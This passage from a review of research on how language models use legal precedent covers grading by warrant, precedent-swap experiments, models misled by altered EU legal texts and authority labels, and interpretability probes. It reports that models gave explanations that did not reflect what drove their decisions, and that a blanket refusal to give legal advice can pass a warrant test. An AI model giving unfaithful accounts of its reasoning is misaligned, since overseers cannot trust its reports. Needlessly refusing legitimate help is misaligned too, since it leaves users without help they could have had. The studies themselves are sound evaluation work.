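Taranukhin and Shwartz have not yet shown that their method finds errors that simpler tests miss. They wrote all six questions and 18 answers in their pilot themselves. One answer cites a real rule that gives 30 days to appeal, but the user has 60 because her opponent is a federal agency. Another relies on *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the abortion decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. Both answers cite real sources on the right subject but fail on warrant. An ordinary answer key would also catch them, because both are wrong. The method would be most useful for correct answers that rest on bad authority, and the pilot has no clear example of one.

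A model can also avoid unwarranted claims by saying very little. In the pilot, the reply "I cannot give legal advice about housing law" passes the warrant test. Taranukhin and Shwartz therefore add a separate score for whether the model should have answered, asked for missing facts, warned the user or declined.

Another objection is that lawyers disagree too much for labels to be reliable. Taranukhin and Shwartz reply that graders can label a question "unsettled" and give a model credit for pointing out the conflict. That works when courts openly disagree, but less well when the dispute is about whether a sentence is a holding or dictum, because a grader may not notice the dispute.

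The method would also take a lot of expert time, which Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate at 125 to 250 hours for 250 questions. Those questions would produce 1,500 to 3,000 claim-authority pairs, leaving about five minutes per pair, which is not long to read a case and check its later history. Evaluators can reuse an ordinary answer key for any number of models, but here experts would have to review each new model's answers, at least for the riskiest claims. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that their proposal would be less urgent if these records rarely changed how systems rank or what evaluators conclude about the systems' high-risk errors.

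## Which cues drive a model's reading of a case

A model can give the right answer about a precedent for a bad reason. It might favour the customer in a dispute like *Harlow* because of the ruling on unseen notices, or only because most of the text it has seen about careless kennels sides with the customer. One way to separate these reasons is to change a single feature of the input and see whether the answer changes, as Arvin did by inventing new case names. A legally important change, such as a different winner in the precedent, should often alter the answer, but changing the order of the two sides' arguments should not.

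### Replacing a precedent with its opposite

The most direct evidence about court precedents comes from Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026). They gave GPT-4o an appeal based on a real case at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The trial court had convicted a senior officer of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supported. The legal question was whether prosecutors had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he had aimed his help at the crimes themselves.

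In half the runs, the model received a real decision by the tribunal's appeals chamber that required specific direction, and this requirement favored reversing the conviction. In the other half, it received a real decision that did not require specific direction. Posner and Saran also varied whether the defendant worked for reconciliation after the war or mocked the tribunal, which should not have affected the legal question.

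GPT-4o affirmed 98% of the convictions when the precedent supported them and about 76% when it did not. The defendant's attitude made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment with the same case, 31 US federal judges were harsher on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent had no significant effect on them.

GPT-4o affirmed three-quarters of the convictions even when the only precedent it was given supported reversal, so Posner and Saran's conclusion that it applies precedent correctly is generous. The experiment treated the precedents as persuasive rather than binding, which left the model free to disagree, but Posner and Saran also suspect a bias towards affirming. The precedent had a stronger effect on GPT-4o's answers when it was asked, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right.

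The two precedents differ in date, length and reasoning as well as holding, and GPT-4o saw only summaries it had written itself. It may have followed the more convincing discussion without considering whether that discussion was part of the holding. One human judge did consider this, and wrote that the later decision deserved to be followed even if its statement on specific direction was "mere dicta". A better control would be to have a model play a Westmark trial judge and give it the paired versions of *Harlow* suggested earlier, in which the same sentence about waivers is dictum in one and the holding in the other.

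GPT-4o's explanations don't reveal what influenced it. In the main experiment, 99% of them mentioned precedent. When Posner and Saran told the model to take sympathy into account, the precedent no longer had a significant effect on its decisions, but 89% of its explanations still mentioned precedent.

They then repeated the experiment 14 times with other models or settings. The precedent had the expected effect in 13 of the repeats, including both that used Gemini 3 Pro. In the remaining repeat, GPT-4.1 was more likely to reverse when the precedent supported affirming.

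### Changing only the recorded outcome

When a model sees a past case, it can respond to the facts or to the result. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*. Their past cases were refund, warranty and similar requests under written policies, including those of Airbnb and Apple, rather than court precedents. They instructed the models to apply the written criteria.

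Yao and colleagues chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each one they wrote near-copies with a few facts changed, some that clearly deserved approval and some that clearly deserved denial. They showed a model three of these alongside the request and made two comparisons:

- **Outcome effect:** the facts of the past cases stay the same, but their recorded decisions change from "deny" to "approve".
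- **Facts effect:** the past cases have no recorded decisions, and cases that deserve approval replace cases that deserve denial.

A positive number in the table shows how many percentage points the change added to the approval rate. The past cases in the second set differ from the request only in facts relevant to the disputed rule.

| Model | Outcome effect, first set | Outcome effect, second set | Facts effect, first set | Facts effect, second set |
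|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

Four models followed the recorded outcomes. The effects for Opus and Terra could be chance, and Sol moved slightly away from the outcomes in the second set. But past cases that deserved approval made all six Claude and GPT models less likely to approve the new request.

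In one example, an Airbnb guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered amenities that did not work but excluded minor inconveniences. Without past cases, DeepSeek approved the request in three of six runs. After seeing three weak requests, such as a complaint about a shower head that sprayed sideways, it approved the guest's request in all six runs. After seeing three strong ones, including a stay with no running water at all, it approved the request in none and called the guest's problem a minor inconvenience.

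Yao and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may respond to facts that the strong cases have and the new request lacks, or the strong cases may raise its standard for approval. The first would resemble distinguishing a case, although the missing fact may not matter under the policy. Researchers could test whether a model responds to relevant differences by making the past cases weaker only in ways that are irrelevant under the policy. A model that applied the policy would not change its answer.

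In the first set, the facts effect was about 25 points both for requests that human reviewers would have approved and for those they would have denied, so the comparison did more than correct DeepSeek's overly generous decisions.

The outcome effect could also reflect reasonable inference, because a past decision on nearly identical facts is some evidence of how an organisation reads a vague rule. When the past cases came from a different request under the same policy, the effect fell from 39.6 points to 6.3, a remainder that could be chance, so DeepSeek was not just repeating the word "approve". But when Yao and colleagues told it that past decisions might be wrong and that the written criteria were decisive, the effect only fell from 39.0 points to 21.8.

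In court, the outcome of a past case often should matter. If the kennel had won *Harlow* on the same facts, a Westmark trial judge would have to rule for the kennel in an identical dispute. Ignoring past outcomes, as Opus and Sol largely did, is reasonable when a written policy decides the question, but it would be a serious mistake with a binding precedent. Researchers could test whether a model treats the two situations differently by presenting the same past cases twice, once as binding decisions and once as unofficial records.

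### Altered laws

In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely too much on misleading legal sources. They used European Union legislation, not court decisions. Each of their 1,127 multiple-choice questions was about how one legal act affects another. The models answered from memory, then with the real texts, and finally with texts that another model had altered to suggest a wrong answer.

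One question concerns the rules that applied to catches of herring and saithe, a relative of cod, at the end of 1983. A new regulation covered saithe, while an older one still covered herring. The altered version of the new regulation has "UNIFORM" in its title and a clause applying it to all fishing voyages completed after publication. It also moves the herring provisions, which makes them harder to find. A reader relying on this text would reasonably conclude that the new regulation covers both fish.

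The table also includes the scores for medical questions with altered background information.

| Model | Law, from memory | Law, real texts | Law, altered texts | Medicine, altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral 3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% | 13.0% |
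| gpt-oss-20b | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% | 18.8% |

Random guessing would score 25%, so most of the models were following the altered texts towards the wrong answers. Gemini must have changed from right to wrong answers on more than half of the legal questions, even though the prompt included a warning that the texts might contain misleading details.

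Molfetta and colleagues describe this as excessive trust in authority, but the models may simply have read the supplied law correctly. Lawyers usually want a model to rely on the supplied text over its memory, and a model without another copy of the regulation may have no way to identify the false clause. Llama resisted the altered texts best but made the most mistakes with the real ones, which suggests that poor reading partly protected it.

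The results also only weakly support the claim that larger models are easier to mislead. The larger Qwen model resisted slightly better than the smaller one, and the two gpt-oss models scored almost the same. Four of the seven models scored lower on the altered medical questions, although Molfetta and colleagues suggest that models are more vulnerable in law than in medicine.

To isolate the effect of authority, researchers would need to keep the false statement the same and change only its source. Some studies outside law have done this. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer to "one source" in one prompt and to a verified source in another. *GradeTrap* (2026) changes the heading above a conflicting answer in an image. Calling it the official answer key influenced the models most, even though they were told to ignore it. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026)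 reports that AI research systems adopted false conclusions from high-authority sources 61.0% of the time and from low-authority sources 46.2% of the time.

A model's explanation may omit the influence of such labels. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured answers labelled with recent dates, but their explanations never mentioned the labels.

A legal version of this control would need two questions, because authority is relevant to only one of them. Suppose a passage about unseen notices comes from the majority in *Harlow* in one prompt and from the dissent in another. The change of source should affect the answer to "Must a trial judge follow it?" but not the answer to "What does this passage say?"

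### How much the advocate matters

Judges also rely on arguments from lawyers who want to win when they read precedents. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much the quality of those arguments affects a model acting as judge. They used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for each side. Twenty model configurations then decided the cases from a summary of the facts, the legal question and one argument per side.

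Each advocate argued both sides, so an advocate that won more than half the time had an advantage other than a better case. The first column of results gives the stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing. The second shows how often reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the result. For the last column, the judge first decided without arguments, then saw one argument for the opposite side.

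| Model acting as judge | Stronger advocate won | Result changed with the order | Result changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

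GPT-5-nano changed its decision after 82% of the one-sided arguments, although it looks the hardest to persuade in the first column. Suttle and Lillis think the model could not tell which of two competing arguments was stronger. Gemini probably resisted persuasion for a better reason, since it also kept its decision after most one-sided arguments.

Suttle and Lillis compared the order effect with how consistently each model decided without any arguments, but repeating the same arguments in the same order would give a better baseline. Without arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, and two runs at that rate would disagree in about 8% to 15% of pairs. The 11% of Gemini's decisions that changed when the arguments were reordered could therefore be ordinary variation, although Claude's 18% is well above what its consistency would predict.

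A stronger advocate may also deserve to win more often because it makes better legal points, and there is some evidence for this. In eight match-ups, two copies of the same model argued against each other, but only one had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. That copy won more often in all eight, though usually by a small margin. Two law graduates also agreed with the models acting as judges that GPT-5.1 was the best advocate. But neither graduate rated GPT-4o the worst, while those models consistently found it the least persuasive.

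Researchers could separate legal content from style by writing the same points in both plain and polished prose, citing the same authorities in each. In another useful test, one advocate would misstate a precedent's holding while the judge had the opinion itself. Suttle and Lillis used real disputes but did not supply the precedents, so their results don't show whether a persuasive argument can make a model misread one.

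### Legal factors in a model's activations

Researchers can also look for legal information inside the model. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, looked for all 26 of CATO's trade secret factors in three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Their method has four steps:

1. Give the model a short invented passage, for example about a company that kept its specifications on a shared drive without access controls.
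2. Record the numbers that one layer of the model computes while processing the passage, called activations, and average them.
3. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from those numbers whether the passage contains a particular factor, such as a lack of security measures.
4. Test the probe on new passages.

The probes ranked passages with a factor above passages without it almost perfectly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored at least 0.998 for every factor in every model. But a classifier that used only words and word pairs, without any language model, was also nearly perfect. The probes may have detected vocabulary rather than a legal concept.

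Zhang and Ashley also used sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A single well-chosen feature scored about 0.95 on average. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same feature was the best predictor of both the factor that someone could work out the secret by taking the product apart and the factor that the defendant had done so. This feature may respond to the general subject of reverse engineering.

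Zhang and Ashley suggest testing with passages that change the legal facts but keep similar wording, for instance by having someone other than the company take the security measures. A kennel version could contrast "the customer had not seen the notice" with "the worker had not seen the notice". A probe that passed this test would show only that the information is present in the model. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers would have to suppress the feature and see whether its answers change.

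### Which words affect the score

Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, measured how individual words in court texts affect a model's answer. The study tested four versions of BERT, an older type of language model, used here to classify text rather than write answers. Each has 110 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The models had to recognise sentences that overrule earlier law and answer CaseHOLD questions.

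The integrated gradients method starts with a blank input and moves towards the real passage in small steps. At each step it measures how much a slight change in each word, or piece of a word, would affect the model's score. Adding up these measurements gives each word or piece a positive or negative value.

All four models scored at least 0.96 out of 1 on overruling. As in LegalBench's overruling task, a single phrase can reveal the answer. The word "disapproved" alone appears 141 times in the dataset. The sentences that do not overrule anything are random, such as one about a syringe in a purse. On CaseHOLD, the models scored between 0.62 and 0.69.

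Belew attributes most of the differences between the models to how they split words. For example, one vocabulary breaks "appellant" into "app" and "ellant". But in the main illustration, two models with different vocabularies have the same word pieces and values, so one set of results may have been copied from the other by mistake.

The values are also hard to interpret. On CaseHOLD, correct answers generally had negative totals, and Belew could not explain why the models with the least legal training separated right answers from wrong ones most clearly. The blank input may be a poor starting point, because a string of zeros is not a neutral legal passage. Belew also cites a theoretical result that methods of this type can do no better than random guessing.

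Even a reliable value would show only that a word affected the score, not that the model understood the word's role in the sentence. A better test would use pairs such as "we disapprove the earlier decision" and "we decline to disapprove the earlier decision." Both contain "disapprove," the word most likely to stand out, but only the first rejects the earlier decision.
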